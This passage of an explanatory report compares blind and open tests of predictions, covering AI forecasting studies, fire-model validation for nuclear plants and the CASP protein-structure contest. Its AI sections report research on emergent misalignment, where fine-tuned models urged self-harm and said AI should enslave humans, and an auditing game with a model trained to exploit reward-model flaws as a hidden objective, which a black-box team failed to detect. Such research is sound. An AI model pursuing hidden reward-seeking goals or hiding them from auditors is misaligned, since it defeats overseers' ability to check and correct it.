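The experts' 2025 forecasts may therefore describe the tools of 2026 better than the tools they were asked about. The forecasts were still wrong, because the question was about a particular trial. But the 19% slowdown would be a poor baseline for forecasts about current tools.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work rather than its speed, respondents reported median gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts these figures. It examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and could inspect the public work of two of them. It is confident that both overstated their gains.

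METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that the staff adjusted their answers because they knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the 2025 trial, though they may have adjusted too far.

In the survey, the median respondent estimated that their work in March 2026 was worth 2 times what it would be without AI, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their later reports match their forecasts. But a match would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the developers in the 2025 trial forecast a 24% saving and later reported a 20% saving, and both figures were wrong.

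### The emergent misalignment survey

Forecasts of safety experiments are much rarer. One of the few examples concerns *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). They trained language models to write code with security flaws without warning the user, and found that the models also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. According to the summary in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the models encouraged users to harm themselves and said that AI should enslave humans.

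Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers to find out whether they could have predicted the results. Owain Evans, a senior member of the team, described the survey when he announced the paper. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental results and judged how surprising each would be, without being told which were real. They found the real results highly surprising. Evans later told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted them.

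The survey guards against hindsight bias. Someone who already knows the result can easily think of an explanation, such as that training on harmful code taught the model to play a malicious character. The result may then seem obvious, even to people who would never have predicted it. The long list also helps keep respondents from inferring the result from the question. If the team had asked only whether training on insecure code would make a model praise dictators, respondents might have guessed that the team asked such an odd question because it had already seen this happen.

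The survey is weaker evidence of how well safety researchers forecast in general. Calling a result "very surprising" could mean giving it a probability of 1% or of 20%, so researchers cannot apply a proper scoring rule to the answers. Evans calls it "a little survey". The team also already had a striking result when it decided to run the survey. To measure forecasting skill, researchers would have to ask for predictions before many experiments, including ones that turned out as everyone expected.

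### The blinded auditing game

Researchers can also withhold a fact about a model and ask others to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's replies during training. They first taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

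Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

This was a test of diagnosis, because the objective already existed and the teams could look for evidence of it in the model. In a forecasting test, the researchers would have described the training and asked what objective would result before anyone examined the model. A team that succeeds at one task may not succeed at the other.

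Blinding was important because a team that knew the answer could have searched the training data for "chocolate" and called its method a success. The researchers later compared eight auditing techniques without blinding, so those comparisons are weaker evidence of what an uninformed auditor would find.

The fourth team's failure is relevant to outside auditors, who often have no more access than that team had. However, it was only one team, and it may have differed from the others in skill or luck. All four teams examined the same model, so the game does not show how often auditors would wrongly report a hidden objective in a harmless model.

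### Why language models are hard to blind

Recruiting 88 experts takes time, and a language model can forecast hundreds of experiments in a day. But a model is much harder to blind than a person. Researchers can hide a results file from a person and ask what else the person has heard about the experiment. A language model's training data may have included the results, and asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. A model that can search the web may also find the results there.

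A prospective test avoids the problem but is slow, so researchers often use backtesting, in which they ask a model about past events as though they hadn't happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak to the model.

When a test uses only questions whose answers are already known, a question's wording can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question to test a model in 2025. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so if the answer is already known, it must be no. Likewise, if a question about whether any model will reach a certain score by 2030 already has an answer in 2026, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection, and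 at least 10% in another, can be deduced this way. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions written from old news reports have a similar flaw, because news reports are mostly about things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would ask this in advance, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. To measure this, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one collection of news questions and gave it no information about the events. It answered up to 80% of the later four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

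Date limits on web searches do not reliably keep out later information. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page that was dated January but mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October, apparently because someone had updated it. Even when every page predates the cutoff, the search engine may rank them using what people learned later. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers can reduce the first problem by searching only sources with trustworthy dates. To avoid the second, they need a search method that does not depend on later knowledge, such as simple word matching, though its results may be less useful.

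A model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly ends, is also unreliable. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied knowing about later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. They acknowledge that it might have guessed, since the press had discussed a possible meeting in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided the developer does not add newer facts to its standing instructions. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

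Finally, a model may copy human forecasts. Many test questions come from public forecasting sites, where people have been posting probabilities for months or years. A model that finds those probabilities can match the human crowd without any skill of its own. Paleka and colleagues propose giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much it improves on that forecast.

They argue that nobody can trust the published results until researchers have ruled out leaks, but they do not claim to have proved that leaks inflated any of them.

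### Choosing the best of many forecasters

Even without leaks, the model that comes top in a comparison may not be the best forecaster. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with repeated flips of a biased coin, which lands on one side two thirds of the time and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. An honest forecaster who doesn't know which side it favours gives heads a 50% chance on every flip and averages a logarithmic score of -0.69. A bold forecaster always gives heads a two-thirds chance, and averages -0.64 if the coin favours heads and -0.87 if it favours tails. The bold forecaster's expected score is about -0.75, so the honest forecaster does better on average. But if another bold forecaster always gives tails a two-thirds chance, one of the two bold forecasters will almost certainly beat the honest one over a long series.

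Forecasts about AI often depend on the same hidden factor, the general speed of progress. If researchers tested 20 models on questions about a single year, the winner might simply be the model that guessed most confidently, and correctly, whether progress that year would be fast or slow. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

Grading errors cause a smaller problem. Suppose a grader labels 5% of cases wrongly at random. A forecaster who is certain that an event will not happen should then forecast 5%, the chance that the grader will record it anyway. The scoring rule still rewards honest forecasts, but of the grader's label rather than the event itself.

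### Predicting benchmark scores from descriptions

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict a benchmark score from a written description of the benchmark. They collected 2,290 GPT-4 and GPT-4o scores from published papers. A language model described each benchmark and how the original researchers had run it, leaving out the benchmark's name and any results. Other models then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

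GPT-5 made the best predictions. Its average error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 points on results from 2025, which came from papers published after its knowledge cutoff. A baseline that always predicted the average score had errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. If GPT-5 had relied heavily on remembered scores, it should have done noticeably better on the older papers.

When the researchers gave GPT-5 ordinary web search, it could identify about 70% of the papers the scores came from, so they replaced ordinary search with a tool that excluded those papers. With that tool, the average error was 14.0 points, only slightly lower than without search.

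The best-blinded part of the study used newly released papers. Park and colleagues had GPT-5 predict 79 results from 52 papers before outside search engines had indexed the papers. They allowed web search but discarded any prediction for which the search had found the paper. The average error was 14.1 points with search and 15.0 without, compared with 25.5 for the baseline. Before their own paper was searchable, they also asked GPT-5 to predict its average error in their study. It predicted 16.0, close to the actual 14.7.

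These forecasts show skill but are imprecise. Their average error is 14 points, so when the forecast is 60, the actual score could easily be 46 or 74. Human forecasters may not do better. In a small trial, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for the baseline. GPT-5 was more accurate than the students on the same questions.

The descriptions may have helped GPT-5 more than a real research plan would, because the model that wrote them had read the finished papers and could have hinted at the result by emphasising what made a benchmark difficult. Park and colleagues checked 60 descriptions and found none that revealed a score. This suggests that explicit leaks are rare, although a rate of up to about 5% would be consistent with finding none in 60. Hints would be harder to detect than explicit scores.

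GPT-5 also had the advantage of predicting how two older, well-known models would do on unfamiliar benchmarks. A developer usually has to predict how a new model will do on familiar benchmarks.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested forecasts of new training runs. They chose eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares, from past competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. For each task, three models proposed and made changes to a working program, then retrained it. One change, adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions, reduced the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

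For half of the cases, the researchers asked for changes that would improve the score, and for the other half, plausible changes that would worsen it. They collected 288 ideas and analysed 269. Five models then predicted the new score after each proposed change, given the program and its original score. To combine the tasks, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task.

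They report R², the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, and the slope of a line fitted to the predictions as a function of the actual changes. Neither shows directly whether a model beats a forecast of no change, but together they allow a rough estimate. If the average change is close to zero, the model's mean squared error as a share of the no-change forecast's is

1 - 2b + b²/R²

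where b is the slope. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 8% |

All five models probably beat the no-change forecast, though Kimi K3 only slightly. Results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

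The figures for direction are less impressive than they look. The models that proposed the changes moved the score in the requested direction about 74% of the time on average, so someone who knew only whether the request was to improve or worsen the score could have predicted the direction about as well as GPT-6 Astra. The forecasting models were not told which had been requested, although they may have been able to guess it from the proposals.

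Judged by the average actual change for a given prediction, the models' forecasts were too extreme, so a user should shrink them towards zero. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, for example, the actual change was about 0.8 on average. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that all the models underestimate the size of changes, because the slope of predicted on actual changes is below 1 for every model. But a good forecaster who is uncertain will also have a slope below 1. Suppose an idea is equally likely to improve the score by 2 units or to leave it unchanged. The best forecast is 1, which will look like an underestimate every time the idea works. An ideal forecaster's slope would equal R². A higher slope means the forecasts are too extreme, and every model's slope is higher than its R².

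The training runs were new, so no model could have memorised their results. But the competitions were public, and the models' training data probably included discussions of which methods worked. The models might do worse on a research problem that nobody has written about. On the other hand, the researchers ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent forecasting error may be random variation between training runs. The experiments had to finish within 15 minutes, so it is unclear whether the same models could predict the results of training a large language model, where a wrong choice would cost far more.

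## Fire and nuclear safety models: blind and open calculations

Nuclear regulators rely on computer programs, called models, to calculate how hot a room becomes during a fire or how reactor fuel behaves without cooling water, because they cannot create these conditions in a working power station. For example, a station's owner might use a fire model to argue that a burning cabinet would not disable the cables to a backup pump on the other side of the room. If the calculation is wrong, the station may have less protection than its owner and the regulator believe.

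In the United States these calculations became more important in July 2004, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed existing stations to replace its fixed fire rules with NFPA 805, a standard that lets owners justify their fire protection by analysing risks and consequences. According to the NRC and EPRI's *Verification and Validation of Selected Fire Models for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2006), owners may use only fire models that are verified, validated and acceptable to the regulator, and only within the models' limits. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, while validation measures how closely its results match real fires.

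### Why a close match can mean little

The most important input to a fire model is usually the fire's heat release rate, measured in kilowatts. McGrattan (2007), in *Evaluation of Fire Models for Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, cites a well-established rule that the temperature rise of the hot gas under the ceiling is proportional to the two-thirds power of this rate.

Suppose the hot gas in a test warmed by 200°C, but a model given a 1,000 kW fire calculated a rise of only 182°C. Raising the input to 1,152 kW would produce an exact match, because the calculated rise is proportional to the fire's power raised to the exponent 2/3, and (1,152/1,000)^(2/3) is about 1.10. In the tests that McGrattan describes, the measured power was uncertain by 17%, so the measurement could not have ruled out the new figure. The modeller could also have matched the test by changing the share of heat that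 the flames radiate or the amount lost through the walls, even if the fault lay in the model's physics.

Most published validation allows this kind of adjustment. Rein, Torero and colleagues (2009) report in *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test* that the large majority of studies comparing simulations with experiments found reasonable agreement. In most of these studies, the modellers ran their simulations after the experiment and had good access to its data.

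### Three levels of information

The *Standard Guide for Evaluating the Predictive Capability of Deterministic Fire Models*, from the international standards organisation ASTM, divides calculations into three kinds by how much the modeller knows.

| Calculation | What the modeller receives | Likely sources of a remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | A basic description of the scenario | The modeller's choices, the model or both |
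| Specified | Detailed inputs, but no results | Mainly the model |
| Open | Detailed inputs and the results | Whatever the modeller could not adjust away |

Comparing the levels helps separate user error from model error. If a blind calculation is poor but a specified calculation of the same fire is good, the modeller probably chose bad inputs. If both are poor, the model is more likely to be at fault, unless the organisers supplied wrong inputs. If only the open calculation is good, the agreement may come entirely from fitting the model to the results. OpenAI's researchers separated input errors from simulator errors in a similar way when they examined their GPT-5.4 forecasts.

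Researchers use these terms less consistently in practice than in the table. Rein and colleagues take "specified" to mean that the modeller receives a finished input file, so the exercise tests little besides the program. McGrattan uses it when modellers receive all the available details but still have to build the input file themselves, which leaves them many decisions, such as how finely to divide the room. He also notes that the predictions he calls blind in his report would be "specified" under the ASTM guide. Anyone comparing two "blind" results should therefore check what the modellers knew.

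### The International Standard Problems

For reactor accidents, the equivalent exercises are the International Standard Problems, in which teams from several countries use different programs to calculate the same experiment. The intergovernmental OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2004), which organises them, first published its procedures in 1977 and endorsed a revised version in September 2003. Karwat (2000) reviewed the first 43 problems and recorded the findings and main experimental uncertainties of each, which matter because a measurement error can make an accurate model look wrong.

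The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency uses the terms "open" and "blind" for these exercises too, and a single problem can include both. Its *Progress in the ASNR COAL reflooding experiments* (2025) describes a problem about pumping water back into an overheated reactor. Overheated fuel rods can swell like balloons and narrow the channels the water flows through. The teams simulated two experiments on bundles of undeformed rods in the open phase and two on a bundle with ballooned rods in the blind phase. They presented the blind calculations at a meeting in June 2025.

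This order lets a team adjust its program to fit the undeformed rods and then find out whether the adjustments still work on ballooned ones. A good blind result would be much stronger evidence than a good match in the open phase, because ballooned rods are what the program has to handle in a serious accident. However, the two phases concern different experiments, so a poor blind result would not show whether the team or its program was at fault. To find out, the team would have to repeat the blind calculation with better inputs.

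### Benchmark Exercise 3

Modellers did repeat their calculations in this way in the third exercise of the International Collaborative Fire Model Project, which the NRC helped to organise. In June 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran 15 fire tests in a room about 22 metres long, 7 metres wide and 4 metres high, taking about 350 measurements in each. Before the tests, modellers could submit predictions for three of them to a third party.

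The modellers knew the room's dimensions, the thermal properties of its walls, the ventilation and the planned power of the fire, 1,000 kW. But NIST had no flow meter on the fuel line, and after the tests it revised its estimate of the power to about 1,150 kW. By the two-thirds rule, even a perfect model given 1,000 kW would have predicted a temperature rise about 9% too low. Modellers could therefore run a second set of calculations, which McGrattan calls "semi-blind", with the revised power but without the temperatures and other measurements from inside the room.

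Stewart Miles of the Building Research Establishment, a British research organisation, made both sets of predictions with two models. CFAST treats the room as a hot upper layer and a cool lower layer, while JASMINE divides it into about 100,000 small cells. Because he applied both models to the same tests, differences between their results are more likely to come from the models than from the person using them. The table shows the main changes he made between the two sets.

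| Input | Blind | Semi-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the fire | 1,000 kW | About 1,150 kW |
| Opening representing air leaks in a closed room | 0.17 m square | 0.289 m square |
| Share of heat radiated by the fire (CFAST) | 35% | 44% |
| Direction of the air supply (JASMINE) | Straight out from the wall | At 45 degrees |

The blind predictions were best for the test with an open door. JASMINE accurately predicted the gas temperatures and the flow of air through the door, and Miles judged that most of CFAST's results agreed well with the measurements.

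The two closed-room tests were harder to predict. The predicted air pressure depended heavily on the size of the leaks, and the opening Miles first used to represent them had only about a third of the area of his second. In the test with mechanical ventilation, the larger opening brought JASMINE's pressure close to the measured value, so most of the error in that test came from the leak size he first entered, which he corrected using better information.

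Other errors remained in the second set. JASMINE tended to predict too little radiant heat in all three tests. Miles attributes this partly to JASMINE's simplified treatment of radiation, in which heat travels only parallel to the walls or straight up and down. CFAST calculated nearly the same radiant heat at every position, although the measurements in the closed room varied widely. Both errors came from the models, so a more accurate leak size could not have corrected them.

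Miles also tried other values for the share of heat that the fire radiates. For CFAST, 50% matched the measured temperatures best. Miles warns that the fuel supply and the heat lost to the walls also affect the temperature, so 50% could fit well because it compensates for an error in one of these.

The forecasts in this exercise were blinded, but the judgements about them were not independent, because each organisation assessed its own model. Contests to predict protein structures avoid this problem by using outside assessors. The report does not rank the models. Miles presents his comparisons mostly as graphs and describes the agreement as "good" or "reasonable".

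NIST had a further conflict of interest, because it both made the measurements and developed one of the models, the Fire Dynamics Simulator (FDS). NIST's first revision of the fire's power, to 1,150 kW, brought FDS closer to the measured temperatures. In 2005 it raised the estimate again, to about 1,190 kW, which made the agreement slightly worse on average. McGrattan says NIST tuned neither the experiments nor the model to improve agreement. The second revision supports him, since a laboratory trying to make its model look accurate would have had no reason to raise the estimate again.

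### The Dalmarnock fire tests

In Benchmark Exercise 3, the modellers knew roughly how powerful the fire would be. In a real building, they would have to predict how the fire spreads from one object to the next. To test how well they can do this, researchers led by the University of Edinburgh set fire to a furnished flat in a 23-storey block in Glasgow in July 2006. The living room contained a sofa, desks, computers and full bookcases, and the fire started in a wastepaper basket beside the sofa.

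Seven teams produced ten simulations between them. They received the dimensions of the flat, a detailed furniture plan, 50 photographs and the measured heat release rate of a replica sofa. They also knew that the researchers had broken a window 800 seconds after ignition. The organisers asked for the most accurate forecast possible, without the safety margins that engineers add when they design a building.

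These forecasts were not strictly made in advance. The teams did not have the measurements, but they knew more than a true forecaster would, because Rein and colleagues gave them all news articles about the fire and a five-minute video showing the fire from outside and the room before and after it. Rein and colleagues say that the Edinburgh modellers submitted their input file before the test, but do not say whether the other teams did.

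For each simulation, the table shows the time to flashover (when most exposed material in the room ignites) and the highest average temperature of the smoke layer.

| Program | Time to flashover (seconds) | Highest average temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| FDS | 80 | 1,150 |
| FDS | 180 | 900 |
| FDS | 180 | 610 |
| FDS | 200 | 720 |
| FDS | 290 | 500 |
| FDS | 720 | 590 |
| FDS | 840 | 690 |
| FDS | 850 | 720 |
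| CFAST | 850 | 790 |
| CFAST | None | 200 |
| Measured | 300 | 750 |

Five of the ten simulations put flashover at more than twice the actual time or did not predict it at all. This error could lead a building designer to think that people had much longer to escape than they did. One simulation was within ten seconds of the right time, but its peak temperature was 250°C too low. With ten predictions spread over such a wide range, one could easily have been close by luck.

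Four simulations predicted flashover within 80 seconds of the window breaking. This could be a coincidence, but knowing when the window broke may have influenced the teams, or the extra air may have caused flashover in their simulations.

Taking the median forecast would have helped with only one of the two measures. The median predicted peak temperature was 705°C, close to the measured 750°C, but the median predicted time to flashover was 505 seconds, more than 200 seconds too late. A building designer usually has only one team's calculation anyway.

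Random variation between fires does not explain the scatter in the forecasts. The researchers also burned an identically furnished flat two floors below, with much more ventilation and slightly less fuel in the basket, and it reached flashover within ten seconds of the first flat's time. Two fires are a small sample, but the forecasts differed by hundreds of seconds.

Rein and colleagues conclude that most of the scatter in the results came from the teams' assumptions and inputs. Published values for how materials burn vary widely, and the teams differed in how much of the fire they calculated and how much they entered by hand. Some used the measurements from the replica sofa, while others thought that sofa had burned too slowly. The choice of program does not explain the scatter, because eight of the simulations used FDS and their results still ranged from 80 to 850 seconds.

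Those who distrusted the sofa data had good reason to. In *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One* (2011), Rein, Jahn and Torero reported that the replica lacked the blanket that had hung over the arm of the real sofa. In later laboratory tests with a blanket, the fire bypassed the arm and released heat roughly three times as fast during its growth. The organisers therefore caused some of what looks like user error at Dalmarnock.

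Knowing the correct heat release rate might not have removed the scatter. In another exercise around the same time, modellers simulated a bedroom fire with ten different programs, and their results varied significantly even when they had the measured rate.

### What happened once the results were known

Rein and colleagues simulated the early part of the Dalmarnock fire again once the measurements were available. They ran many simulations, adjusting uncertain inputs until the results agreed acceptably with the measurements. Errors in the average temperature of the hot layer fell from 20–500% in the advance predictions to 10–50%. Errors at individual points in the room fell from 20–800% to 20–200%.

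The improvement has at least two causes. The researchers had better information about the burning sofa and blanket, which would help anyone predict a similar fire. They had also tuned the model to this particular fire, which might not help with any other. To learn how much each contributed, they would need more than this one fire. They would have to keep all the settings unchanged and predict a new fire before seeing its results.

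The team's choice of grid shows how tuning can mislead. The simulation divided the room into cubes, and the team tried sides of 5, 10, 15 and 20 centimetres. Smaller cubes should represent a fire more accurately, but the two largest sizes matched the measurements better, probably because errors from the coarse grid cancelled out other errors. Choosing the grid by the match alone would therefore have led to a worse calculation. The team settled on 10 centimetres, which was fast enough, followed published advice and gave a good match.

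Validation after the fact is therefore more useful for finding a model's faults than for confirming its accuracy. If modellers can adjust the inputs freely and still can't reproduce a fire, something is probably missing from the model or the data. At Dalmarnock, large errors remained close to the flames even after adjustment, so users have good reason to distrust the model there. The closer match elsewhere in the room is much weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because the modellers kept adjusting the inputs until they got it.

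### How the US nuclear regulator uses this evidence

NUREG-1824, the NRC's main validation study, compares five fire models, including CFAST and FDS, with six series of experiments, one of which was Benchmark Exercise 3. The NRC produced it with EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and published a draft for public comment in January 2006. The study follows the ASTM guide and gives a range of accuracy for each model's predictions. ASTM warns that its guide is not an acceptance test and that validation for one kind of fire does not carry over to others. The owner of a power station therefore has to show that the fire being modelled is similar enough to those in the experiments.

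The comparisons in NUREG-1824, published in its final form in 2007, were open. According to Rein and colleagues, the modellers had access to the results. Modellers had submitted some predictions for Benchmark Exercise 3 before the tests, but NUREG-1824 does not rely on them.

The study also depended heavily on NIST. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and EPRI list NIST staff among the writers of the volumes on CFAST and FDS, both of which NIST had developed. A NIST researcher who had helped run the Benchmark Exercise 3 tests wrote the volume on experimental uncertainty. An NRC researcher co-wrote both model volumes, and outsiders could comment on the draft, which gave some protection against bias. But the developers of the two models knew the test results when they ran the calculations.

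A supplement followed in 2016. ASTM recommends it for a detailed discussion of how researchers have verified and validated the fire models used for US nuclear power stations.

The open comparisons in NUREG-1824 are defensible. The modellers entered the power of each fire as an input, so the study tested how well the models predict how hot a room gets when the fire is already known. Rein and colleagues, who are sceptical about predicting the growth of a fire, accept that current models predict conditions away from the flames well once that growth is known. If the owner of a power station assumes a deliberately severe fire, the model may not need to do more than this. The safety of the station then depends on whether the assumed fire is severe enough, which the validation did not test.

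The main danger is that the owner will expect the model's error in a new room to be the same as in the open comparisons. Suppose a model came within 15% of the measured temperature rises in those comparisons, and now predicts that a cable will become 150°C warmer. If the cable fails after a rise of 180°C, it appears safe, because a rise 15% higher than predicted would be only 172.5°C. But if measured rises in similar rooms are typically 25% higher than blind predictions, the real rise would be 187.5°C and the cable would fail.

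## Protein structures and blood flow: blind tests with outside assessors

In Benchmark Exercise 3, each organisation judged its own fire model. Biologists run a contest that separates the roles much more fully, even though no regulator requires it. Different people supply the answers, make the predictions and judge the predictions.

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding the shape by experiment is expensive, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains. Every two years since 1994, a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well researchers can calculate the shape from the protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids.

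### Who knows what

CASP gets its targets from laboratories that have just worked out a structure or expect to soon. A laboratory can offer a target by web form, by email or by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that can delay the structure's release for eight weeks. If the organisers accept the target, they ask the laboratory to block public access to any information about the structure. CASP's call for targets rules out papers, preprints and conference material until the predictions have been submitted. In return, CASP invites the laboratory's researchers to co-author papers about the round.

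The organisers then publish the sequence. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, automatic servers usually have 72 hours to respond and teams with human experts have two weeks. Each may submit up to five structures. The 2026 prediction season was planned to end on 31 August, and laboratories had until 1 September to hand over their measurements. The organisers therefore did not need to hold any answers while the contest was open. The blinding still depends on the laboratories keeping their results secret, since a researcher could tell a friend on a competing team.

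Assessors from outside the organising committee judge the entries. CASP (2026) bars them from making predictions in the part of the contest they assess, and bars participants from contacting them directly. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the assessment as blind. Each entry carries a group number instead of a name, but this does little to hide a group that is far ahead of the rest. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 was group 427 in 2020, and its accuracy made it easy to identify.

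Assessors may add new measures of accuracy, so the scoring rule is not completely fixed in advance. If they knew who had submitted each entry, they could choose a measure that favoured a particular entrant. CASP also has them apply the previous round's criteria where possible, so readers can see how much a change of measure affected the results.

For complexes, in which several protein chains fit together, the organisers release information in stages, as the fire engineers did. In 2024 they first withheld the number of copies of each chain. Many groups still worked it out for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes. The organisers later supplied the numbers, along with about 8,000 ready-made structures for many of the targets. The extra structures generally did not improve the best results but helped some weaker groups, so part of the gap between groups was probably due to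 computing power.

### How the scores work

The main score for a single protein is called GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts how many amino acids are close to their measured positions:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the largest percentage of amino acids that the program can bring within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, and the other terms use limits of two, four and eight ångströms. If 160 of a protein's 200 amino acids are within one ångström, 180 within two, 190 within four and 196 within eight, the percentages are 80, 90, 95 and 98, and the score is their average, 90.75. A prediction with roughly the right shape gets partial credit. The score covers only the main chain, so a prediction can score high even if the side groups, which often matter for attaching a drug, are in the wrong place.

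For complexes, the assessors check which parts of the chains touch. If the real chains touch at 50 places, and a prediction has 40 contacts of which 36 are real, its precision is 36/40, or 0.9, and its recall is 36/50, or 0.72. The score combines them as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.8.

Computers calculate both scores, which leaves an assessor little room for favouritism. But numerical scores are a poor measure of loose resemblance, so assessors have also judged the hardest targets by eye, and blinding matters most for those judgments.

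### What the contest established about AlphaFold

DeepMind had a strong interest in the results because its parent company, Alphabet, wants to use such programs to develop drugs through a subsidiary, Isomorphic Labs. The first AlphaFold won the 2018 round, the first in which researchers correctly calculated the overall folds of most proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold2 raised the median score of the best entry for each target above 90. In their overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, CASP's organisers (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) write that AlphaFold2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins.

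AlphaFold2 was trained on structures in the Protein Data Bank. If DeepMind had reported the same scores on structures already in that archive, sceptics could reasonably have asked whether the program had memorised the answers or whether DeepMind had picked easy proteins. At CASP, DeepMind did not choose the targets, have the answers or calculate the scores, so readers could accept the result without trusting the company or understanding the program.

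Later rounds added evidence from people with no stake in AlphaFold's reputation. DeepMind did not enter in 2022, but nearly all the leading teams used AlphaFold or a modified version, and predictions of complexes became far more accurate. The comparison in the 2024 round, CASP16, included AlphaFold3's results, although DeepMind had restricted access to the program.

| Type of target in 2024 | AlphaFold3's result |
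|---|---|
| Single proteins | Slightly worse than the best group |
| Protein complexes | Slightly worse than the best group |
| RNA (a chain molecule related to DNA) | Worse than the best group |
| Proteins with small, drug-like molecules attached | Clearly better than every participating group |

Kryshtafovych and colleagues call AlphaFold3 a modest improvement on AlphaFold2 overall. By contrast, Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026 that its newer system "more than doubles the accuracy of AlphaFold 3" on a difficult benchmark of proteins with attached molecules. The claim may be correct, but it comes from the company's own test.

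Blind tests can also show that claims are overstated. In 2024, deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold, was usually no better than older methods at predicting RNA and DNA structures, although some researchers had said it had solved them. Both approaches did very badly when no similar structure was available to copy. A likely reason is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from.

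CASP now has a conflict of interest of its own, because DeepMind gave it money after the US National Institutes of Health did not renew its funding in 2025. A 2025 forum post by boboviz, relaying a report by the news outlet STAT, describes a one-time gift of undisclosed size that would support the contest for about 12 months. John Jumper of DeepMind also sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. These ties could give the company some influence over what CASP tests, but outside laboratories still hold the answers and outside assessors still judge the entries. The choice of subjects for 2026 shows no sign of favouritism, as it concentrated on problems that deep learning had not solved.

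### The latest rounds

In CASP16, 110 groups submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. Scores for single proteins were barely higher than in 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to errors in the measurements, which limit how closely any prediction can match them. Some predictions are now good enough to reveal errors in the measured structures, and one assessor suggested possible corrections to three structures. If a laboratory made such a correction before the scoring, the predictions would have influenced the structure they were scored against.

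The typical contact score for complexes was about 0.8, counting only the best entry from any group for each target. This overstates how well the field can predict complexes, because nobody knows beforehand which group will do best on a given target. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. Complexes of antibodies with the molecules they bind were especially difficult. The group that did best on them combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method, but scores were still poor for three of the eight targets.

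CASP17 took place in 2026, with 269 groups registered. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Xinhua news agency report, say that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system generates candidate structures with several prediction programs and then selects among them. The reporters got this information from the supercomputer center, which is part of the winning team. They give the team's rankings but not its scores, so their report does not show whether predictions of antibody complexes have become accurate or are only better than other teams' predictions.

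### The shortage of targets

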